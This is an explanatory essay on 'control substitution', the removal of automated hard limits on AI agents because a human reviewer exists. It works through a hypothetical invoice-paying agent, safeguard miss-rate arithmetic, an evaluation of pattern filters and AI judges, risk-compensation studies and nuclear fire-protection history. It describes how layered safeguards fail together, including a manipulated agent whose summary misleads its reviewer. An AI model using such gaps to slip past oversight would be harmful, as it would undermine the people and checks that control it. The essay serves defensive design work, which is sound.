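# When human review replaces automated safeguards in AI agent systems

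## How a human checkpoint can weaken a layered defense

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts over several steps toward a goal a user has set. It may search files, run code, send messages or make payments. A mistaken or manipulated agent can do damage before anyone notices, so organizations that use agents rely on both automated restrictions and human reviewers as safeguards. A designer who has added a human reviewer may conclude that an automated restriction is no longer necessary.

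Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers' invoices, and the payment software refuses anything that would take the day's total above $10,000. Every few weeks a genuine invoice for $14,000 arrives and somebody has to pay it by hand, so the designers add a step in which a manager approves or refuses each payment. Since the manager now sees every payment, the designers remove the cap. The company still has one safeguard, but a forged invoice for $60,000, which the cap would have blocked, will now be paid if the manager carelessly approves it.

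### Human review and hard limits

Human review means that a person approves, monitors or checks what a system does and can stop or reverse it. What review can achieve depends largely on its timing. A manager who approves payments beforehand can prevent a bad one, while a manager who watches them go out can stop a run of bad ones after the first few. An auditor who checks the ledger afterwards can only try to recover the money. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describes four levels of human involvement in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the first three, a person approves every action, only significant steps, or only critical ones. In the fourth, the agent works without approval, and somebody may audit its actions later.

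A hard limit is an automated block that the person at the checkpoint cannot override, although someone else in the company can change the settings. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, combines hard limits with human approval. An agent needs a person's approval to change something in a live system and is not allowed to delete anything there. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, also uses both. The model can request certain steps that only an outside approver can approve or reject, and the run stops when it reaches a budget measured in text processed, tool calls and dollars.

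In a layered defense, or defense in depth, engineers arrange several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers have used the idea most prominently, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests it for general-purpose AI. An invoice agent with a cap and a manager has a layered defense. The designers then used control substitution, which means removing, loosening or not building one safeguard because another is present.

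Under that definition, a missing limit counts as substitution only if it is missing because there is a reviewer. A system with a reviewer can lack a limit for unrelated reasons, such as a tight budget or a hazard that nobody foresaw, so calling the gap substitution requires some record that the reviewer was the reason for it.

### Four forms of control substitution

Lifting the cap is the clearest case of a human checkpoint weakening a layered defense. Someone removes an existing safeguard, which usually leaves a record, even if it is only a changed setting and a date.

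Designers who expect human review may also never build a safeguard. If the company had planned on a manager's review from the first day, it might never have written a cap, and an investigator would find no decision to examine. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe an organizational habit that produces this result. An organization puts a professional in the loop and relies on that person's judgment instead of analyzing whether the tool suits a high-risk task. Kroll and colleagues argue that this also shifts responsibility to the worker, who takes the blame for failing to catch the tool's mistake.

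A milder version keeps the cap but lets the manager waive it for one payment at a time. The software refuses the $14,000 invoice by default, but the manager can approve it with a click. This is common advice. IMDA gives a payment above a preset amount as an example of a step that should require approval, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a formula under which an agent must ask a person whenever a cost exceeds its "autonomous spending limit". That is not a hard limit in the sense used here, because a person can approve a higher amount, but the agent still cannot exceed it without someone's consent.

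The remaining form is legal. A statute might require firms to cap automated payments, with an exemption for any payment that a person has approved. The exemption removes this requirement for all firms at once, and each firm can then decide whether to keep its cap for those payments.

### What two layers are worth together

The share of harmful actions that a safeguard stops is its catch rate, and the share it lets through is its miss rate. The two add up to one. If two safeguards are independent, the share of harmful actions that gets past both is the product of their miss rates:

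share passing both = limit's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate

Suppose the cap misses 10% of harmful payments, because some forgeries are small enough to fit under it, and the manager misses 20%. Together they let through 2%. Without the cap, 20% get through, which is ten times as many as with both safeguards and twice as many as with the cap alone. These figures are invented, but whenever the reviewer's miss rate is higher than the limit's, a company that replaces the limit with the reviewer lets more harmful actions through than it did at the start.

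The same multiplication explains why engineers like layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent and all must fail before harm occurs, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than the single technique's 1%.

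Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not make failure of the other more likely. A shared weakness breaks this. Imagine that the manager never opens the invoice and sees only a summary that the agent has written. A forgery good enough to fool the agent will then probably fool the manager as well, and the manager's 20% miss rate, which may be accurate for invoices in general, says little about the invoices that matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that checks with a common data source or a common mistaken assumption may fail together, so their number alone offers little assurance. The formula that holds in every case is this one:

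share passing both = reviewer's miss rate × share of the reviewer's misses that the limit also misses

The last term equals the limit's ordinary miss rate if the layers fail independently, but a shared weakness raises it, to as much as one.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far the combined miss rate of real agent safeguards departs from the product of their individual miss rates, which is the rate expected if they fail independently. The test used 560 harmful agent actions written and labelled for the purpose. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns that flag dangerous commands. The others were AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and rule on it. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If those failures were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would pass both safeguards, and 1.3%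 did. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would together miss 1.1% under the same assumption, but they missed 5.2%. Safeguards that work by different means therefore seem to combine better. Yang detected no link between the failures of the patterns and those of the judges, but this does not demonstrate that they are independent. The experiment also had no human reviewer and no attacker who adapted to the defenses.

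A spending cap and a manager might resemble the mixed pair, because the software only compares a sum with a total, and a persuasive forgery cannot change that comparison. That is a reason to keep both, but it does not follow from Yang's numbers.

Under the general formula, removing a limit changes nothing if the limit stops no harmful action that the reviewer would miss, because the last term then equals one. For example, when Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the text patterns, the patterns' own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (on a stricter count, which treats referral to a person as a miss), but the pack caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had let through. A designer could have removed the pack without weakening the combined defense, but could have learned this only by testing the whole arrangement, not from the pack's own score.

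Yang also found that the results depend on what one assumes about the human reviewer. One AI judge often answered "review", meaning that a human should decide, instead of "allow" or "block". The judge missed 9.8% of harmful actions if only an outright block counts as a catch, but 1.4% if every referral counts too. The lower figure assumes that the reviewer would stop every harmful action referred to them, which nobody had tested.

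### The case for replacing a limit

Automated limits get in the way of legitimate work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with assumed error rates in which two automated filters, one on a model's input and one on its output, together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The designer Don Norman observed in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that when a safeguard obstructs the job, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. An accounts department similarly defeats a payment cap when it splits a $14,000 invoice into two smaller ones to be paid on different days. A manager's recorded approval may be safer than a cap that everyone has learned to evade.

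A fixed limit also cannot take context into account. The cap blocks a genuine invoice for $14,000 and passes a forged one for $900, while a manager who knows the suppliers might get both right. Rules work worst in situations their writers did not anticipate. Yang's text patterns missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections used to help develop them, but 52.9% in a collection about cloud services and related systems, which the patterns did not cover.

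A limit enforced in code also needs upkeep. Somebody has to write it, test it and revise it as the business changes, and the code can be wrong. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts in its budgets, so an agent that handed work to another agent could end up with a larger allowance than it began with. It also did not enforce a dollar budget once it was exhausted. Until the next version fixed both faults, the budget did not work as a hard limit for anyone relying on it.

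A subtler argument is that safeguards can make the people working alongside them less careful. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, partly because each guard leaves the work to the others. By that logic, a manager who knows about the cap might check invoices carelessly, and would take more care once it was gone. The size of the effect is uncertain. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on it and that the conclusion depended on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's model, each extra guard subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, and a force of six is worthless. When Bunn assumed instead that each extra guard cuts the others' effectiveness by a twentieth, the force as a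 whole approached complete effectiveness and stayed there.

There is a real case for replacing a payment cap with a manager's review, and it is strongest when there are few payments, the manager knows the suppliers, and the cap mostly blocks legitimate payments.

### What the limit did that the reviewer may not

A miss rate doesn't reflect how much money each missed action loses. The cap limits the company's losses to $10,000 a day, even if the agent has been deceived and the manager is asleep. Without the cap, the company could lose everything in the account in one day. A reviewer can make that less likely but can't guarantee a limit on the loss. For a company that could survive losing $10,000 but not everything, the cap may be worth more than a lower average loss.

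The ceiling also holds at any volume, because the software checks the thousandth payment the same way as the first. People who answer many approval prompts, most of them harmless, tend to look less closely as they go on, which is known as approval fatigue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer deterministic defenses, which always treat the same case the same way, because they are "not prone to human error". That is slightly overstated, since humans write the rules. But a faulty rule keeps the same fault until someone fixes it, so a tester can look for it in advance, whereas nobody can predict when a reviewer's attention will lapse.

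It is risky to assume that the manager's miss rate will stay the same after the cap is removed. The manager then has to do some of the work the software used to do. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a mathematical model of human analysts with limited capacity, which predicts that sending them every alert an AI system flags does not catch the most attacks. Sagan's argument implies that the manager would be more careful without the cap, while the analyst model suggests that a heavier load would make the manager less effective. A designer would have to measure which effect is larger in the particular office, because the manager's performance with the cap in place doesn't show this.

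Another danger is that people may take more risks when they have a backup. Norman gives the example of machinery with a second limit detector, where people become willing to run past the first because they expect the second to catch any problem. With an invoice agent, the reliance can be mutual. The designers lift the cap because a manager checks every payment, and the manager, who hasn't been told about the change, approves payments quickly because the software has always refused outrageous ones.

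## What studies of risk compensation show

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one has gained a protection. Researchers have studied it mostly in drivers, who are free to go faster when engineers make cars safer. In a smaller set of experiments, they have studied inspectors who know that a colleague or a robot has already checked the work. The manager who approves invoices resembles those inspectors. The findings apply only by analogy to the designers who lifted the payment cap, because the designers decide which protections exist instead of working under them.

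### Peltzman's argument about car safety rules

In the mid-1960s the US government began requiring safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. The economist Sam Peltzman wanted to know how many lives the rules had saved. He recalls in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong) that he asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts. The assistant compared that estimate with the actual rate and could not find any benefit.

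Peltzman (1975) used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. According to the summary in Vrolix's *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), he found that regulation had not changed the highway death rate, that some of the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that property-damage accidents had increased.

To explain this, Peltzman assumed that drivers want safety but also want "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and whatever else a person gains by driving less cautiously. More intensity raises the driver's chance of death. A seat belt makes that increase smaller, so drivers would tend to choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

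Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, and the driver responds by speeding enough to have 50% more crashes. The driver's risk of death is then 0.5 × 1.5, or 75% of what it was. The driver would have to crash twice as often to cancel the belt's benefit. Speeding is a rational response here, because the driver is safer and arrives sooner. But a pedestrian has no belt, and now faces 1.5 times the old risk from that driver.

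The theory does not predict how much safety drivers will trade away, and that became the main dispute. Peltzman's own monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), described the evidence only as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no sign of compensation.

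### Wilde's claim that people hold risk at a target

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that people continually compare the risk they feel with the level they are willing to accept, and adjust their behavior to close any gap, as a thermostat does with temperature. If a new guardrail makes a road feel safer than that level, drivers speed up until it no longer does. On this view, compensation cancels nearly all of a safety measure's benefit in the long run, unless the measure changes the level of risk people accept, for example by rewarding drivers who have not crashed.

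Supporters of Wilde's theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Traffic deaths and injuries fell sharply immediately after the switch, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within a year. On Wilde's theory, drivers would have felt endangered at first and then relaxed. The pattern also fits the simpler explanation that people are careful with an unfamiliar task until they get used to it.

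The theory is hard to test, partly because it does not explain how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it. Test results also depend on the unit of measurement. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, applies the theory to accidents per hour of road use. If drivers respond to a better road by covering more distance each hour at the same hourly risk, accidents per kilometre fall without contradicting the theory.

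If the same held in offices, adding or removing a cap in a system that already had a manager would make no lasting difference to the company's losses. A designer would need good evidence before assuming this.

### The Munich taxi study

One of the best direct tests of Wilde's claim used taxis in Munich. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They had done well in tests but were not yet widespread in the early 1980s. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) report an experiment that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because careful drivers might otherwise have chosen the better brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

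The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, but the difference could have been chance. In Vrolix's account, their drivers also went faster, braked extremely hard more often, took sharper turns and kept less accurately to their lanes. They got into more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. A further year of the company's records showed no overall difference in the number or severity of accidents, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

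This is good evidence that the drivers changed how they drove. It is weaker evidence that they compensated in full, because a study can miss a modest benefit. Taxi drivers also have more reason than most people to use better brakes to shorten their trips.

A disappointing accident record does not always come from risk-taking, either. Vrolix describes a study by Evans and Gerrish of two-vehicle crashes in five American states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, most likely because the car behind had ordinary brakes and could not stop as quickly. The net effect was close to zero. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely (plus or minus 15 points) to hit a moving car ahead of them, and Evans and Gerrish suspected that riskier driving was the reason.

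### Seat belt laws and the case against full compensation

Seat belts allow a cleaner test, because pedestrians and cyclists do not wear them. If belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav looked for this effect in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Every state but New Hampshire adopted a general belt law in those years, at different times and with different enforcement.

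States with higher seat belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, possibly because people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous. The pattern would otherwise suggest an even stronger effect than Peltzman claimed. To separate the effect of belts from that of dangerous driving conditions, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, using only changes in belt use caused by the laws. As belt use rose, deaths inside cars fell and deaths outside cars showed no significant change. They estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year.

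That was less than half the benefit the federal government expected. Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to how the government calculated its estimate, rather than to risk compensation.

The result has held up well. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced it and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a car just for an unworn belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among occupants, and most estimates showed no rise in deaths among other people. But when Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, a switch to the stricter kind of law was linked to more deaths among people outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis. One of Cohen and Einav's own regressions also linked strict laws to more of these deaths, which they could not explain.

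Some earlier studies found clearer signs of compensation. Vrolix reports that Evans and Graham (1991) estimated that belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states with weaker enforcement, they found that deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Even those figures imply a large net gain. In the years that Cohen and Einav studied, roughly 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would be 2,800 fewer deaths, while a 14.3% rise in all other deaths would be about 700 more.

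Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observe that most tests of car safety policies have found compensation, but that they relied on aggregate data, which cannot show whether the drivers who gained a protection were the ones who became less careful. A few experiments followed individuals. In one that Vrolix describes, people drove go-karts around a track, and those who started without a belt drove faster after putting one on. In another, Dutch motorists who did not normally wear belts sped up when the researcher made them wear one, and were later more likely to follow other cars closely.

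The road evidence thus supports partial compensation in some circumstances. For seat belts it counts heavily against Wilde's prediction that the benefit will disappear.

### When compensation is likely

In a 2000 lecture reviewing the debate, the injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund described the hypothesis as people "using up" the extra safety by acting more riskily, and proposed four conditions for judging when they will. In Vrolix's summary, people are unlikely to compensate for a measure that they do not notice, or that does not affect them physically or change how safe they feel. They also need a motive to change their behavior and the freedom to do so. Somebody whose behavior is tightly controlled has much less of that freedom than a driver on an empty road.

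These conditions help explain why the evidence on anti-lock brakes differs so much from the evidence on seat belts. A driver feels better brakes at every hard stop and can use them to arrive sooner, whereas a belt does nothing useful until there is a crash. Several researchers cited in Vrolix's review conclude more generally that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that reduce injuries. This explanation is imperfect, because wearers do notice their belts, and some studies of airbags, which only reduce injuries, found signs of more aggressive driving. Hedlund's conditions can help a designer guess where compensation will occur, but they do not show how large it will be.

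### Checkers who know of another checker

A driver using adaptive cruise control has a job closer to the invoice manager's. The system keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and the driver has to notice when it fails and take over. Vrolix reports a closed-track trial in which 18 drivers had to brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front. They braked within a safe time about a third less often with the system on. In another study, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system stopped working.

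In a related effect called social loafing, people put less effort into a task when they work in a team than when they work alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this also happens when the teammate is a robot. Forty-two students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and the students had to move a small window over them to see any part sharply, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long.

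Some of the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, and were told to find what it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task but missed five in the last quarter. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those who worked after the robot found 3.3.

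The human checkers missed 16% of the defects without the robot and 34% with it. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students in the robot group moved the window as diligently as the others but paid less attention to what it showed. If so, a company could not use the time each reviewer spends on a case to confirm that the reviewer is careful.

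By the same numbers, removing the robot would be a mistake. It marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its correct marks in place, each student and the robot together missed about 1.7 defects. A student working alone who missed 16% of all 96 would miss about 15, assuming the other 91 defects were about as hard to find as the five the robot didn't mark. Students were more careful without the robot, but not nearly enough to make up for losing it.

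The experiment has several limits. The participants were all students, and the main result is based on five defects. The students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. Loafing is also only one possible explanation. By the last quarter, the students working alone had searched 240 images for defects, while the robot group had yet to see a defect that the robot had not marked. The robot group may have been out of practice, or had good reason to expect no unmarked defects.

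Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found a similar effect when two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less and less often, and they missed more defects than people who checked alone. But the effect does not always appear. In a study where people filled gift bags with cotton balls, those who worked with a robot tended to report less effort but performed no worse.

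How hard people check seems to depend heavily on how reliable their partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which describes experiments with pairs of human inspectors, notes that earlier research found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable. With a poor partner, people sometimes worked harder. A manager who reviews an agent's payments may therefore check them less carefully as the agent improves. The manager would then no longer expect bad payments, even though the agent would still make a few.

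### Sagan's three ways that redundancy can backfire

Scott Sagan's argument about guards at nuclear sites brings together effects that the road studies and inspection experiments treat separately. He gives three ways an extra safeguard can make a system less safe.

Adding a safeguard can create a common failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, an additional guard could be working for the attackers and help them past all the others. In software, adding a reviewer can create a similar opening if the reviewer's account can switch off the other controls, because an attacker who steals that account can disable them all.

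Guards can also shirk, each relying on the others. The experiment with circuit boards offers some support for this, although the second check still caught most of what the robot missed. Shirking makes a layered defense worse than a single safeguard only if the loss of care outweighs what the extra layer catches.

Sagan calls the last one overcompensation. People who believe that a system has become safer may use it in more dangerous ways, as Peltzman's drivers did. Of the three, this is the closest to control substitution, because those people can include the managers who set the rules. A company that raises its agent's daily limit from $10,000 to $100,000 because it has hired a second reviewer is overcompensating if the reviewer catches too little to justify the higher limit.

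Sagan shows how these things can happen but not how often, and the experiment by Cymek and colleagues cannot establish how often they happen in nuclear security.

### What is known about designers

None of these experiments or accident statistics covered people deciding which safeguards a system should have. Someone else had chosen the drivers' protection, and the inspectors could not remove the robot. The research makes it plausible that designers relax limits when they add a reviewer, but it does not measure how often they do.

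Three of Hedlund's conditions seem to hold for a designer who adds a reviewer. The designer knows about the reviewer, has a motive to loosen the cap because it blocks genuine invoices and causes complaints, and is often free to loosen it unless another department or a regulator controls the setting. The remaining condition, that the protection affects the person, is less clear. A driver feels new brakes working, but a designer who believes a manager is checking payments may hear nothing about it for months, so a mistaken belief can last a long time.

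Designers probably differ from drivers in other ways too. A driver who has sped up can slow down at the next bend, but a deleted cap is still gone on the day the manager is distracted. The person who deletes it may also bear little of the loss, which puts the company's customers or suppliers in the position of Peltzman's pedestrians. However, a company can require designers to write down their reasons and test the new arrangement before they change anything, which drivers don't have to do. With those checks, designers might compensate less than drivers do, or might do it deliberately and for good reasons.

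Researchers could test this directly by giving engineering teams the same agent to design, telling half of them that a person will review its actions, and comparing the limits that each team builds. Real decisions also provide evidence. Some nuclear plants relied on operators instead of fire barriers, and Uber disabled emergency braking in a test car. Records of such decisions can show why a particular safeguard was missing, but they are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because investigators tend to examine systems after something has gone wrong.

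## Nuclear plants that relied on operators instead of fire barriers

Around 2000, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that many nuclear plants lacked the fire protection that regulations required for their cables. Some owners were relying on operators to work valves, pumps and switches by hand if a fire damaged the cables. Over the next several years, the NRC had to decide when operators could replace a fire barrier, and both the agency and the industry put their reasons in writing.

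A fire barrier is a wall or a wrapping that works even if nobody has noticed the fire, and no one on shift can waive it. It shares these advantages with a hard limit, though it isn't strictly one because it isn't automated. Operators have to do more than the manager who approves invoices, who only has to refuse a bad payment. They have to reach the right equipment and take the right action before time runs out.

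### Browns Ferry and Appendix R

A nuclear plant has more than one set of the equipment it needs to shut down and cool its reactor, in case one fails. Engineers call each set a train. On March 22, 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged power, control and instrument cables belonging to redundant trains. Investigators found that the cables ran too close together for the trains to be independent, according to the NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005), a proposal to change the fire rules.

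The fire burned for nearly eight hours and disabled many circuits in the first 15 minutes, according to a letter to the NRC from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The letter quotes a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which describes how operators kept one of the reactors under control after its emergency safety equipment failed. They used a few other pieces of equipment that had survived by chance. The operators were able to save the reactor only because that equipment still worked.

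In 1980 the NRC adopted Appendix R, a set of fire rules for plants licensed before 1979. The rules are meant to keep at least one train able to bring the reactor to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot and needs cooling. Where redundant trains share a fire area, the owner can separate them with a barrier rated to withstand fire for three hours, a barrier rated for one hour, or more than 20 feet of space with nothing combustible in it. The last two options also require fire detectors and an automatic suppression system, such as sprinklers.

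The rules prescribe these protections because engineers cannot predict where a fire will start or how it will spread. The three-hour barrier needs no sprinklers because the NRC thought a fire was highly unlikely to burn longer than that without anyone intervening. None of the three options depends on a person to keep the fire away from the second train.

Many of the plants had already been built, and some could not easily comply. The NRC therefore let owners propose other methods and request exemptions, and it approved a large number of them for 60 owners. Some exemptions allowed specific operator actions, so an owner could legally rely on operators instead of a barrier, but only after the NRC had examined the particular case.

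### The failure of Thermo-Lag

Many owners complied with Appendix R by using Thermo-Lag, a material that encloses electrical conduits and cable trays. In the early 1990s it turned out that Thermo-Lag barriers would not last the required one or three hours. POGO wrote that the material burned like "treated plywood".

Plants also used people as a stopgap, organizing fire watches to look for fires in the affected areas. POGO objected that a watch can only find a fire after it has started and does nothing to shield the cables. It quoted Congressman Edward Markey on watches that people had missed because of sleep, a stuck elevator and a heroin overdose. POGO was campaigning against the NRC's policy and chose striking examples, and its letter does not show how often people missed their watches.

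The NRC told owners to upgrade the barriers or comply in some other way. In 1998 it issued binding orders to owners who were making too little progress, and by 2001 those owners had reported the work complete. But a new inspection program that began in 2000 found many plants that had neither fixed their Thermo-Lag nor separated their trains by the required distance. Some were relying on operators as a "permanent solution" without asking for approval, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Expectations with Appendix R Paragraph III.G.2 Operator Manual Actions* (2006).

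An operator manual action is a step operators take outside the main control room to bring the reactor to hot shutdown or keep it there. Suppose a fire damages a cable, causing a valve to close and cut off cooling water. A working fire barrier around the cable would have kept the valve open. Without one, an operator has to realize that the valve has closed, walk to it and reopen it by hand before the reactor overheats.

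### Were the operators the reason for the missing barriers?

NRC staff thought that many owners had used operators to avoid "expensive and burdensome" work on their Thermo-Lag barriers (NRC, *Regulatory Analysis of Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions Proposed Rule*, 2004). On their account, the motive was cost, and having operators available made it seem acceptable to leave the barriers as they were. This is good evidence of control substitution, but the staff were inferring the owners' motives, so a plant's own record of the decision would be stronger.

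At a meeting on June 20, 2002, a representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, agreed that manual actions were widespread. The representative said that these actions followed the industry's understanding of past practice and NRC guidance, and that unapproved ones had become common before the trouble with Thermo-Lag. If so, the failure of Thermo-Lag cannot explain every missing barrier.

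Some owners argued that a neighboring paragraph of Appendix R allowed manual actions where trains shared a fire area. Others argued that the rule allowed manual actions because it did not specifically forbid them. The NRC rejected both arguments because the rule listed the acceptable methods and manual actions were not among them. The agency maintained that its position had not changed since the rule took effect in 1981.

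The owners had some reason to be confused, because the NRC had approved particular manual actions at individual plants and another part of Appendix R allowed such actions. In its *Response to Public Comments on the Proposed Operator Manual Actions Rule*, the NRC also left open the possibility that it had sometimes failed to object to the practice, but held that any such failure did not change what the rule required.

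On either account, owners of plants that lacked fire barriers cited operators' actions as their way of protecting the reactor, which makes this control substitution. It is less clear how many of these owners had chosen not to repair a barrier and how many had never planned to build one.

NRC staff wrote in 2004 that unapproved manual actions were typically "a compliance issue" and not a significant safety issue. From March 2003, inspectors recorded them as violations, but of low or no safety significance if the actions met interim criteria. But the staff worried that operators might be unable to carry out some actions, because there were no general criteria and it was unclear how each plant owner had decided that its operators could do the job.

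### Operators in place of automatic systems

The NRC had already warned, in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), of a recent increase in plant changes that might inappropriately credit operator actions in place of automatic systems. Crediting an action means counting on it when showing that the plant is safe. Some owners had also changed how quickly operators were supposed to respond.

In November 1995 the owner of Prairie Island, a nuclear plant in Minnesota, tested an emergency intake pipe meant to supply cooling water after an earthquake. Even with the river at its normal level, the pipe delivered less water than the design required. The owner decided that operators would make up for this by shutting off nonessential uses of cooling water. To allow time for this, it assumed that an intake canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour after one.

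The NRC objected to both parts of the plan and took enforcement action. The plant's safety analysis had never covered reliance on the canal, and operators might skip a step or take a wrong one, with consequences nobody had analyzed. The owner had used operators to make up for inadequate equipment, though it had not removed an automatic system, and it needed a doubtful assumption to show that they would have time to act.

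The other main example was Salem Unit 2, in New Jersey. After a leak of reactor coolant, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs out, the plant has to switch to recirculating the water already used. In the design the NRC had approved, some valves moved automatically and operators carried out more than 10 steps, starting when an alarm showed that the tank was low.

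In March 1996 the owner rewrote the procedure, which left operators less time and in some cases would interrupt the flow of water to the reactor core. The owner assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to complete the switch after a small leak. The NRC reviewed the procedure in April 1997 and found too little evidence that operators could finish in time in the hardest case, when a valve between the tank and a pump failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews who tested the procedure had never had to deal with it. The owner's analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes.

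Both changes raised what the NRC called an unreviewed safety question, meaning they might make an accident more likely or more serious, create a new kind of accident, or reduce the margin of safety. Such a change could still be acceptable, but the owner needed the NRC's approval before making it.

The NRC sometimes accepted extra tasks for operators. One plant owner changed the system that takes samples after an accident in a way that required operators to take more steps to start it. The NRC concluded that this raised no unreviewed safety question because the system did not help control an accident, other ways of taking samples remained available, and an operator's mistake would have had a negligible effect. The NRC thus gave more weight to the consequences of an operator's failure than to the number of steps.

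### The rule on safety limits

The NRC relied partly on Generic Letter 91-18, its guidance on equipment that no longer works as designed, to review such changes. If an automatic system that protected a plant's safety limits (bounds on conditions such as reactor pressure) was faulty, the owner could not count it as working on the grounds that an operator could do the same thing by hand. The letter stated that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

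Operators could still act to make the plant safe, but the owner could not use their ability to do so as a reason to treat the automatic protection as intact. Manual action could replace other automatic functions, but the NRC expected few such replacements to qualify, and then only until the owner had promptly repaired the automatic system. The NRC replaced the letter with new guidance in 2005.

An industry standard that the NRC also used added that operators could perform a safety-related action only if a single error in one step would not take the plant outside its design requirements. An invoice manager working without the payment cap would fail a test like this.

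### The 2005 proposal

By 2003 the NRC faced the prospect of many exemption requests from owners who were already relying on unapproved manual actions. It decided to change the rule instead, and published its proposal in March 2005. The proposal would have given owners a fourth way to comply. They could have relied on manual actions without asking for an exemption if the actions met set criteria and the area where the fire might occur had detectors and automatic suppression.

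Among the existing options, only a three-hour barrier needs no detectors or sprinklers. The NRC did not think people were nearly as dependable as that barrier, so it compared manual actions with the one-hour barrier and the 20-foot gap, and insisted on the automatic equipment that both of those need. The sprinklers would also have given operators more time by slowing the fire's spread. For the company with the invoice agent, a similar rule would let the manager take the place of the cap only if software still screened every payment for signs of fraud.

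Fourteen individuals and organizations sent about 80 comments, and most of them opposed the proposal. The industry objected mainly to automatic suppression, which it estimated would cost between $10 million and $100 million per site. It argued that each plant had already worked out where it needed sprinklers, and that adding more could increase the risk of flooding. The NRC answered that an owner might not have to cover a whole fire area with sprinklers, and that the flooding risk depended on the plant.

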